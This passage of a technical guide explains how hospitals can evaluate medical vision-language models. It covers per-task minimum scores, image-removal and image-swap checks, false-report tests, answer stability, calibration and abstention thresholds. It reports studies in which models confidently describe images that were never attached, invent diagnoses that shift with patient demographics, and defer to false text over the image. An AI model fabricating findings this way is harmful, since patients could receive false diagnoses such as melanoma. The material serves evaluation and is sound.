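and MiniCPM-V2 gets 39.0, although GPT-4V had the higher published total. But MiniCPM-V2 scored only 35.9% on severity grading, barely above chance, and the clinic should buy neither.

A weighted average lets a high score on one task make up for a low score on another. Each critical task therefore needs its own minimum score, and the lower end of the confidence interval should be above that minimum. This requires enough questions for each of these tasks. If the minimum is 80%, a model that gets 36 of 40 questions right doesn't pass, because its 95% interval starts at 77%. A model that gets 90 of 100 right passes, because its interval starts at 83%.

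Which tasks are critical depends on the use. The hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs can ignore sides, because the flag only changes the order of reading. For a model that drafts reports, a confusion of left and right could lead someone to put a drain into the healthy side of the chest. A specification for drafting chest X-ray reports might look like this, with invented figures:

| Task | Questions | Weight | Minimum | Model X | Model Y |
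|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the finding | 400 | 30% | 75% | 96% | 86% |
| Severity or size | 200 | 20% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Side | 200 | 20% | 95% | 88% | 99% |
| Change since the last X-ray | 200 | 15% | 70% | 86% | 78% |
| Recognising a normal X-ray | 200 | 15% | 90% | 97% | 95% |
| Weighted score | | | | 89.9% | 87.6% |

Model X has the higher weighted score, and it would score much higher than model Y if the test covered only naming findings. But it gets the side wrong on 24 of 200 X-rays, compared with 2 for model Y. Model X fails, while model Y meets every minimum even at the lower end of its confidence intervals.

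Minimum scores can also exclude a good model by chance. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 74% chance of passing all six. The hospital should therefore reserve minimums for tasks where an error could change a patient's treatment, and include enough questions on those tasks that a good model is unlikely to fail through bad luck.

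## Checking that the model uses the image

A model can do well on questions about images without using the images, so an evaluator has to test separately whether the images affect its answers. The usual method is to change the image, or the text that comes with it, and see how the answers change. Most of the leading models tested so far use the image to some extent, but the text often accounts for much of their score. When a written report accompanies the image, their answers mostly follow the report.

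### How a model can score well without looking

A model can sometimes guess the right answer from the wording of a question alone. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. One of the systems was a medical language model that received only the text. On 452 of the questions, each about a finding that a radiologist had marked, the right answer was always "yes", and the text-only model scored 91.8%. It scored 46.4% on 1,400 questions with a nearly even mix of answers.

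The answer options can also reveal which one is correct. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) noticed this while building a benchmark of radiology cases with five options each for *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*. The correct diagnosis was the longest option in over half of the cases, so someone with no medical knowledge could have scored above 50% by always picking the longest one. Models were 5 to 10 points more accurate on these cases, and the team removed many of them.

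Models may also have seen the questions, or similar ones, during training. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that when given no images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher if the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about that benchmark. They also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models in the comparison, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that a model can get a top score on ReXVQA using only patterns in the text, but it doesn't show that the other models got their scores that way.

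### Five checks and their expected results

| Check | Result if the model is reading the image |
|---|---|
| Remove the image | It points out that the image is missing, or scores near chance on questions that need it |
| Use another patient's image | Its answer changes if the new image calls for a different answer, and otherwise stays the same |
| Blank the relevant region | More answers change than when an equal area elsewhere is blank |
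| Add a false report | It keeps the answer that the image supports, or points out the conflict |
| Offer a plainly wrong answer | It almost never chooses it |

It makes sense to start by removing or swapping images because this takes little work, whereas blanking a region requires a specialist to mark the finding on each image.

### Removing the image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from diagnostic questions published by the medical journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones.

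A high score without the image is not necessarily a fault. These questions describe a patient, and a doctor would also use the patient's age, symptoms and history to work out which diseases are likely. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks for the study judged that the text was enough to answer most of the JAMA questions. GPT-5's small drop on JAMA without the images therefore reflects the questions more than the model, and a JAMA score is poor evidence of how well any model reads images.

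To get around this, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many of them ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still scored 37.7% without the images, when guessing would give 20%. It seems to have got most of its hints from the answer options, because its score fell to 20.0% when the team replaced all four wrong options with answers from other questions.

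### How much of the score the image accounts for

On these 175 questions, GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. The chance level is 20%.

| Source of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0 |
| Question and options | 17.7 |
| Image | 28.6 |
| Total | 66.3 |

The image's share of the points above chance is

(with image − without image) / (with image − chance) = (66.3 − 37.7) / (66.3 − 20) = 62%.

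This figure has several limits:

- **It is a net result.** GPT-5 answered 116 questions correctly with the images and 66 without them, a gain of 50. The images may have corrected 50 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 70 and spoiled 20.
- **It gives the text credit for overlap.** If a model could answer a question from either the text or the image, the calculation counts that point as coming from the text.
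- **It doesn't show what in the image helped.** The model may have recognised the disease, or something that often appears with it, such as a tube.
- **Refusals distort it.** GPT-4o scored 46.3% with the images and 3.4% without them, because it usually declined to answer. The formula then gives an impossible 163%, although declining was the right response.
- **The sample is small.** If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 28.6 points is about ±10.

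Asadi and colleagues use a simpler measure, the score without images divided by the score with them. Four leading models from 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their scores on average across six benchmarks. The ratio doesn't correct for guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% without them, by guessing at random, gets a ratio of 50/70, or 71%, even though it learned nothing from the text.

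The difference is clear on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each. The scores without images come from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Image's share of points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 69% |

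GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same with images, but GPT-5.1 gained more from them. Gemini 3 Pro gained the most, though part of its gain may come from declining to answer more often when the image was missing. It scored 37.9 points without images, and the images added another 39.9, which conflicts with the paper's claim that every model scored more points without images than the images added.

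Some benchmark makers remove questions that models can answer without the image, and the number removed depends heavily on the rule they use. Asadi and colleagues drop a question if any of the models under comparison answers it correctly without the image, which removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so the rule would remove that many by chance. Yao and colleagues drop a question only if four text-only models all answer it correctly. Four models guessing in the same way would all be right on only 0.16% of questions, but this rule leaves in many questions where the text helps.

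### Descriptions of images that don't exist

Removing the image also tests whether a model detects that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these invented descriptions mirages.

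In another test, the team asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of image, 200 times each, without attaching any image. Its answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which arguably misled the model, but an app could send the same prompt if a patient's upload failed. The patient might then receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

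*Hearsay* (2026) reports that when three frontier models were given the same prompt template without an image, the diagnoses they invented varied with the patient's demographic details. Some replies included a warning that the image was missing but still gave a diagnosis in the diagnosis field. In the group of prompts where demographic details made the most difference, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses came with such a warning. Hospital software that saved only the diagnosis field would lose the warning, so an evaluator should check both that field and the rest of the reply.

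The wording of the prompt also affects the text-only baseline. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without telling it. Evaluators who announce the removal may therefore underestimate how much of the score comes from the text. It's unclear why the announcement matters. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of the internal activity of two open models, suggests that some mirages occur because the model treats an imagined image as real, and others because it picks an answer that the text makes likely. Its evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish either cause.

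### Replacing the image with another patient's

When the image is missing or useless, a model may give a default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues showed models random noise or a photograph of a cat in place of the X-ray. Three models that do use X-rays either declined to answer or said that the finding was absent. On the questions they answered, these models would score about the same as the percentage of correct answers that were "no". They would seem not to need the image if that percentage were 80%, and to depend on it heavily if it were 20%.

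Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem, because the model still has a real X-ray to read. For each question, Lotfinia and colleagues tried two replacement X-rays, one with the same correct answer as the original and one with the opposite answer. They counted how many of a model's correct answers changed after each swap. An ideal model would change every answer after the opposite-answer swap and none after the same-answer swap.

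| Model | Changed after opposite-answer swap | Changed after same-answer swap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

(Gemma's difference covers only questions that it answered after both swaps.)

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed, which is why the same-answer swap is a necessary control. The other three models use the image, but they kept about half of their answers when the new X-ray made those answers wrong. On questions that need the X-ray, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was only 4.6 to 10.4 points higher than the text-only model's.

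Gu and colleagues made a similar swap on 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. They say the drop suggests that models rely on fragile associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder.

The same numbers are good evidence that GPT-5 uses the image. A model that ignored the image would give the same answer to both versions of a question and could be right on only one of them, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it answered both versions correctly at least 35% of the time. GPT-4o's scores of 36.7% and 41.7% add up to 78%, which doesn't show whether it uses the image.

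An image-swap test can't show which part of the image a model uses. Suppose many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A model that recognises only the drain would pass the swap test but miss collapsed lungs in patients who haven't yet been given a drain.

### Blanking the relevant region

Covering the finding tests whether the model's answer depends on that part of the image. Lotfinia and colleagues put a black rectangle over the region a radiologist had marked on 452 X-rays. They also covered an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest, because a black rectangle might confuse a model wherever it is.

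| Model | Correct answers changed, finding covered | Correct answers changed, other area covered |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% |

The marked region matters more than the other area for all three models, but only slightly more for Qwen. A reasonable benchmark for the first column is below 100%, because the rest of the image often contains enough evidence for a correct answer. Some findings affect both lungs, for example, and the rectangle covered only one marked area. When two radiologists read 100 of these X-rays with the finding covered and were told to judge from the rest of the image, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other changed 13.3%.

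The marks were also imprecise. Two radiologists checked 120 of them, and one rated only 58 as accurate and the other only 47. An evaluator should therefore compare the model's answers when the marked area is covered with its answers when the control area is covered. If possible, the evaluator should also compare them with the answers of clinicians who see the same covered images.

### Adding a false report

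In a hospital, an image usually comes with text, such as the reason for the scan or an earlier report. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 chest X-rays, each with text from the patient's record, and asked whether each X-ray was normal or abnormal. The study then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

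| Model | Matching X-ray and text | False text | Wrong X-ray | Text only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2 VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

In the "wrong X-ray" column, the answer in the text still counts as correct, so a high score means that the model ignored the new X-ray.

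GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can read X-rays to some extent, since they scored well above the chance level of 0.50 with the X-ray alone. Once they had the text, the X-ray did not improve their scores, and false text misled them in most cases. Telling models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. An earlier study, *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), found a similar reliance on text in six open models tested on chest X-rays and on eye images used to detect glaucoma.

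There are good objections to reading this as a simple failure. The correct answers came from the radiologists' reports, so the matching text often contained the answer, and a model could hardly do better by looking at the X-ray. It is also reasonable for a model to rely on a radiologist's report if its own readings are right only two-thirds of the time. The test allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model could not indicate that the text and the X-ray disagreed. The results are still a serious warning for any hospital where a report might be out of date or filed under the wrong patient.

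Irrelevant text did much less harm to the strongest models. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented older reports, mostly about other parts of the body, such as a knee or a wrist. These described normal results if the chest X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. With all five reports added, GPT-5 fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.86 to 0.85, while LLaVA 1.5 fell from 0.79 to 0.66.

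Even a genuine report in the prompt makes a model less sensitive to the image. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) put 14 questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays to MedGemma-27B, then swapped in a different X-ray, usually of the same patient, and asked again. When the prompt included the original report, 4.26% of the answers changed, compared with 20.94% when it didn't. The effect was in the same direction in two Qwen3.5 models and in LLaVA-NeXT, and warning MedGemma that the report might be wrong made almost no difference.

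Most answers should not have changed, because the swap altered the correct answer in only 21% of cases. More worryingly, the few changes the model made when it had the report didn't follow changes in the findings. In a version of the test with a slightly different prompt, MedGemma changed 4.3% of its answers where the correct answer had changed and 4.8% where it had not. Results also differed between findings, which the averages don't show. Without the report, for example, the model nearly always answered "yes" to five of the 14 questions, whichever X-ray it was given.

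### Offering a plainly wrong answer

A model that understands an image should easily reject an absurd description of it. In *Medical-Checklist*, Limanond, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) built 65,464 tests of this. Each shows an image with two captions, one of which has a medical term swapped for a random one of the same type. In one example, the wrong caption calls a plain chest X-ray an arteriogram, an image of arteries filled with dye.

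The four medical models tested scored between 49.7% and 61.8%, where guessing would score 50%. LLaVA-Med scored 54.3%, but only on the 48.4% of tests that it answered in the required format. After extra training on the format, it answered every test and scored 65.1%, so its original score partly reflected trouble following instructions.

Medical-Checklist has two weaknesses as a test of image use. First, many wrong captions make no medical sense, so a good language model might reject them without seeing the image, and there is no text-only baseline to rule this out. Limanond and colleagues argue that LLaVA-Med would have scored almost perfectly if the text were enough, but LLaVA-Med is a weak model, and a stronger one might succeed from the text alone. Second, they didn't check whether a clinician could always tell which caption was right. They checked 100 samples, but only to confirm that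 their software had identified the medical terms correctly.

Running the test with and without the image solves the first problem. Gu and colleagues did this with GPT-5 after replacing all four wrong options in the 175 NEJM questions with irrelevant ones. GPT-5 scored 90.9% with the images and 20.0% without them. That 71-point gap is the clearest evidence in their study that GPT-5 was using the images. GPT-5 scored only 66.3% with the original options, so the implausible wrong options also made the questions much easier.

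### Results on newer models

The best-known numbers come from models that are no longer current. Gu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, the benchmark scores in *Mirage* are for 2025 models, and the strongest models in the false-text study were GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The four models in Medical-Checklist are even older. These studies are a good reason to run the same checks on Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, but not a basis for predicting the results.

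Some of the findings extend to models released in 2026. In July 2026, *Hearsay* reported that frontier models invented diagnoses. Lotfinia and colleagues included Gemma 4 in their image swaps, and a report had the same effect on the two Qwen3.5 models as on MedGemma. The results also depend on the questions, since five open models scored at chance on MMBU's closed questions without the images.

### Which checks a hospital needs

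The hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs can skip the first two checks. Its prompt contains the same question for every patient and no other text, so without the X-ray a model would have no information to distinguish one patient from another. It would answer "yes" equally often for patients with and without a collapsed lung, and its sensitivity and specificity would add up to about 100%. A model with 86% sensitivity and 95% specificity must be using the X-ray.

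The hospital still has to find out what in the X-ray the model is using. It has already excluded patients with chest drains. Staff mostly use portable X-ray machines for sicker patients, so the model could be recognising the type of X-ray rather than signs of disease. To check this, the hospital could measure sensitivity and specificity separately for portable X-rays.

The false-report check matters most for a model that drafts reports, because its prompt may include the patient's earlier reports. The hospital could take 100 normal X-rays, attach an earlier report of fluid around the lung to each, and count how many drafts say the fluid is still there.

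## Checking stability, confidence and invented findings

A model that uses the image can still change its answer when a clinician rewords the question, give a wrong answer with high confidence, or describe a finding that isn't there. Evaluators can test for all three with the images already collected for the main test. Most published results come from small open models, but a brain MRI study, the benchmark MedBench v5 and a few measurements of confidence include leading commercial models from earlier in 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of this research covers Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

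### Counting changed answers

To test stability, the evaluator repeats each question after a change that shouldn't affect the answer. The change can be a new wording, a new order of options, or a slight adjustment to the image's brightness, crop or noise. A specialist should confirm that the altered images still support the same answers, because cropping the top of a chest X-ray, for example, can cut off the area where a small collapsed lung is easiest to see.

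Repeating some questions unchanged also helps, because some commercial models vary their answers even at their least random setting. If 2% of answers change on a plain repeat and 10% change after rewording, the rewording accounts for only about 8 percentage points.

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when its individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly, and does so again after the images are made slightly darker. If 12 right answers became wrong and 12 wrong answers became right, its accuracy is still 85%, but 24 answers changed because of the brightness.

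The usual measure is the flip rate. Researchers calculate it either as the share of all rewordings that change the answer or as the share of questions where at least one rewording does. The second figure is always at least as high. If each of five rewordings has an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, the answer will change at least once for about 41% of questions (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Rewording the question

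In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested how rewording affects answers to 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote the new versions, and GPT-5-mini kept those it judged to have the same answer as the original for every possible X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with 91.6% of these judgements in a sample of 500. People did not formally check the new versions, so some of the changed answers may be reasonable responses to a question whose meaning had shifted.

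Most of the models were small and open. On the images from the US, the share of rewordings that changed the answer ranged from 3.3%, for a version of MedGemma-4B trained to be consistent, to 36.8% for the radiology model RadFM. The original MedGemma-4B changed 6.7% of its answers on the US images and 13.1% on the Spanish ones. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 19.3% and 22.8% of theirs, but they were tested only on the 500 questions that had caused the most trouble across models, so these figures probably overstate how often their answers would change on ordinary questions.

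Some kinds of rewording changed answers far more often than others. Replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed 6% to 8% of answers. Changing the phrasing of the question, such as from "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?", changed 25% to 35%. MedGemma-4B also tended to answer "no" to formal questions and "yes" to casual ones. Putting every question into one fixed template reduced its flip rate from 15.6% to 12.4%. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by always using the same prompt instead of letting clinicians type their own questions.

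Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded refusals, unreadable answers, and replies such as "possibly" and "cannot determine". A change from "yes" to "cannot determine" therefore doesn't count as a flip, though a clinician would notice it.

### Reordering slices and options

The best evidence on commercial models comes from *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026), which used brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had tumours that had spread to the brain from elsewhere in the body. Tissue tests had confirmed every diagnosis. The models could choose either diagnosis or "UNSURE", and any change among these three answers counted as a flip.

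In the table, the first figure in each cell is for contrast-enhanced scans and the second is for T2 scans, which highlight fluid.

| Model | Slices in reverse order | Diagnoses listed in the other order | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6% / 14.4% | 5.6% / 11.1% | 5.6% / 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% / 21.1% | 6.7% / 11.1% | 3.3% / 11.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.8% / 16.7% | 14.4% / 16.7% | 8.9% / 5.6% |
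| MedGemma-27B | 23.9% / 48.9% | 59.1% / 67.8% | 19.3% / 27.8% |

GPT-5.4 was fairly stable on contrast-enhanced scans. It changed its answer for 5.6% of patients, but that is only five people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 12%. MedGemma-27B, the only medical model, changed its answer for most patients when the prompt listed the two diagnoses in reverse order.

Some changed answers correct an earlier mistake, so Khoramfar and colleagues also counted how many right answers each model lost. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 14.0% of its right answers on T2 scans when the slices were in reverse order. In the same test, GPT-5.4 changed its answer about which side of the brain the tumour was on in up to 20.5% of cases, although the individual images had not been mirrored. A model that drafts reports should therefore be tested with reversed slices and questions about which side a finding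 is on.

The study didn't vary the brightness, crop or noise of its images. A model's sensitivity to those changes may depend on the scanner and on how the hospital's software prepares images, so a hospital should measure it on its own images anyway.

### Stable answers that don't depend on the image

A model that answers "yes" to everything has a flip rate of zero. To detect such cases, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, combined rewording with image removal and sorted each answer into one of four classes:

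| | Answer changes when the image is removed | Answer stays the same when the image is removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer to every rewording** | Ideal | Dangerous |
| **Answer varies with the wording** | Fragile | Worst |

The researchers tested two small chest X-ray models, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, and versions of both that they had trained to answer reworded questions consistently. The US set had 98 questions and the Spanish set had 861, but only 78 of the US questions and 732 of the Spanish ones were usable for LLaVA-Rad.

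| Model | Flip rate, US | Dangerous, US | Flip rate, Spain | Dangerous, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 25.5% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma-4B, some layers retrained | 20.4% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers retrained | 4.1% | 78.6% | 23.8% | 60.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, retrained | 21.8% | 56.4% | 25.4% | 44.7% |

Retraining made MedGemma-4B much more consistent, but it also greatly increased the share of answers that stayed the same when the image was removed. LLaVA-Rad's flip rate of 1.5% and accuracy of 82.6% on the Spanish set are less impressive than they seem, because 81% of the correct answers in that set are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would be almost as accurate.

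Across the ten results, the flip rate and the Dangerous share have a correlation of −0.89. This is partly because the four classes add up to 100%, so a lower flip rate leaves more room for Dangerous answers. The very high flip rate of the original MedGemma-4B on the Spanish set may also be misleading. The paper calls that set a "flip bank", which suggests its questions had already made a model change its answer.

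The class names are also misleading, because an answer's class doesn't depend on whether it is correct. On the Spanish set, 6.2% of the original MedGemma-4B's Ideal answers were correct, compared with 96.2% of its Dangerous ones.

As in other image-removal tests, a model's default answer can distort the result. If a model answered every question correctly with the image but always answered "yes" without it, 81% of its answers on the Spanish set would count as Dangerous. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with a Dangerous share above 50%, a rule that would flag this model. LLaVA-Rad's 98.5% is still worrying, but it should be compared with 81% rather than zero. Replacing the image with another patient's X-ray, instead of removing it, avoids this problem.

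The Dangerous answers were also more confident on average than the Fragile ones. A hospital that accepted only confident answers could therefore reject many that depend on the image and keep many that don't.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Take ten answers:

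| Confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

(5/10) × 30 + (5/10) × 20 = 25 points.

Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which calibration doesn't show. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, equal confidence in 12 and lower confidence in 4. The AUROC is therefore (9 + 6) / 25, or 0.60.

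An evaluator could remove the calibration error by relabelling 90% as 60% and 60% as 40%. The AUROC would still be 0.60, because the order of the answers hasn't changed. The new labels would be more honest, but no better at picking out the wrong answers. (A real test needs hundreds of answers, since one more right or wrong answer in a group of five moves the share by 20 points.)

### Three ways to measure confidence

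- **Stated confidence:** the evaluator asks the model how sure it is, for example as a percentage. This works with any model.
- **Token probability:** the evaluator reads the probability that the model assigned to its answer. If "yes" had a probability of 0.8, the confidence is 80%. Many commercial models don't provide these numbers.
- **Agreement between samples:** the evaluator asks the same question many times with some randomness. If 17 of 20 replies give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 85%. This also works with any model but costs 20 times as much.

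*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* applied the third method to eight open models. All were overconfident by 19 to 34 points. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, was right 65.1% of the time with an average confidence of 95.4%. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and no style of prompt helped consistently.

Relabelling worked much better. A standard method, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts a model's confidence into the accuracy observed on a set of practice questions. For the medium-sized models, it reduced the average error of stated confidence on open questions from 41.9 points to 4.2. As in the ten-answer example, it didn't change the AUROC. Adding a signal of whether the answer was grounded in the image raised the AUROC by about 5 points on average.

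The evidence on commercial models is mixed. On chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) reports a calibration error of 41 points for GPT-5.1 and 11 for Gemini 3 Flash. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that follows a diagnosis step by step, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best match between confidence and correct diagnoses, and several open and medical models had negative scores.

If a model's confidence ratings hardly vary, they don't help users decide which answers to check. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found this problem in Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini. Their average confidence in their first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, and nearly the same for easy and hard cases. The correlation between the models' confidence and the dermatologists' was at most 0.18. Even when Gemini 3 Flash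 rated its confidence 5 out of 5, its diagnosis agreed with the dermatologists' only 67% of the time.

A more accurate model's confidence is not necessarily more reliable. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested small open models on brain MRI and found that the most accurate model was also the most confident when wrong, with an average confidence of 96.8%. Extra training may help. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) used it to reduce the calibration error of two small models by at least 60% without making them less accurate.

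### Where uncertainty fails and what it can predict

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of measuring uncertainty on 1,680 validation questions from GMAI-MMBench. Eleven of the twelve models tested were open, and the other was GPT-4.1-Mini, a small commercial model that is now old.

For 11 of the 12 models, the probability a model gave its chosen option letter was among the best ways to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it needs just a single reply. Its highest AUROC was only 0.72, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Some methods that separated answers less well were better calibrated, so the best method depends on whether a hospital wants to filter answers or show confidence scores to clinicians.

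For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, uncertainty estimates were most informative on the kinds of image where the model was most accurate, and so where they were least needed. They separated right answers from wrong ones best on MRI, where the model answered 69.3% of questions correctly. On microscope images of tissue and on endoscopy, it was right only about a third of the time, and no uncertainty method had an AUROC above about 0.60. This pattern was common but not universal among the other models.

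Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, and the models mostly chose one of the remaining wrong options with about the same confidence as before. A hospital therefore can't rely on low confidence to show that the right diagnosis is missing from the options.

Uncertainty was more useful for predicting which right answers would change. When the team added a "none" option but kept the correct one, the right answers that became wrong had been more uncertain from the start. The best method predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-Mini. The values fell to 0.65 and 0.63 when "none" replaced the correct option. An evaluator could use uncertainty to choose which answers to retest with new wording, but it is too weak a predictor to show that an individual patient's result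 is reliable.

### Choosing an abstention threshold

A hospital can set a minimum confidence and pass every answer below it to a clinician. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the result in terms of coverage (the share of questions the model answers) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong). The table shows 1,000 answers from a hypothetical model.

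| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 70% | 800 | 110 | 80% | 13.8% | 110 |
| 90% | 500 | 40 | 50% | 8% | 340 |
| 95% | 200 | 12 | 20% | 6% | 612 |

The 90% threshold avoids 90 errors but withholds 110 right answers, about 1.2 for each error avoided. Raising it to 95% avoids 28 more errors but withholds another 272 right answers, nearly 10 for each error, and leaves clinicians to do most of the work themselves.

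In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), raising the minimum confidence from 6 to 10 increased the average quality score from 0.471 to 0.642 but cut the number of outputs kept from 4,634 to 53.

Two models are comparable only at the same coverage. If one answers 80% of questions with a risk of 12% and the other answers 50% with a risk of 8%, the evaluator should raise the first model's threshold until it also answers 50%. The evaluator should use practice cases to choose the threshold, as with the prompt.

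### Questions with false premises

A model's answer can include a finding that isn't in the image, place a real finding on the wrong side, or exaggerate its severity. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that such statements can be fluent and medically plausible, so a reader may not notice the errors without looking at the image.

The simplest test for invented findings is to ask the model to describe normal images, then count the abnormalities it reports. The evaluator should also count missed findings on abnormal images, because a model that calls every image normal would pass the first test.

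A harder test uses questions that contain a false premise, such as "Which lobe contains the mass?" when there is no mass. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, included such questions in Multi-Med, a benchmark of 1,000 questions on CT, MRI, chest X-rays, pathology images and ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). It has 250 ordinary questions, 250 paired with an unrelated kind of image, 250 that quietly assume something false, and 250 that openly suggest a false answer.

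| Model | Ordinary | Unrelated image | False premise | False suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.8% | 98.8% | 92.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.0% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 34.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2% | 86.0% | 70.0% | 21.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2% | 52.4% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.8% |

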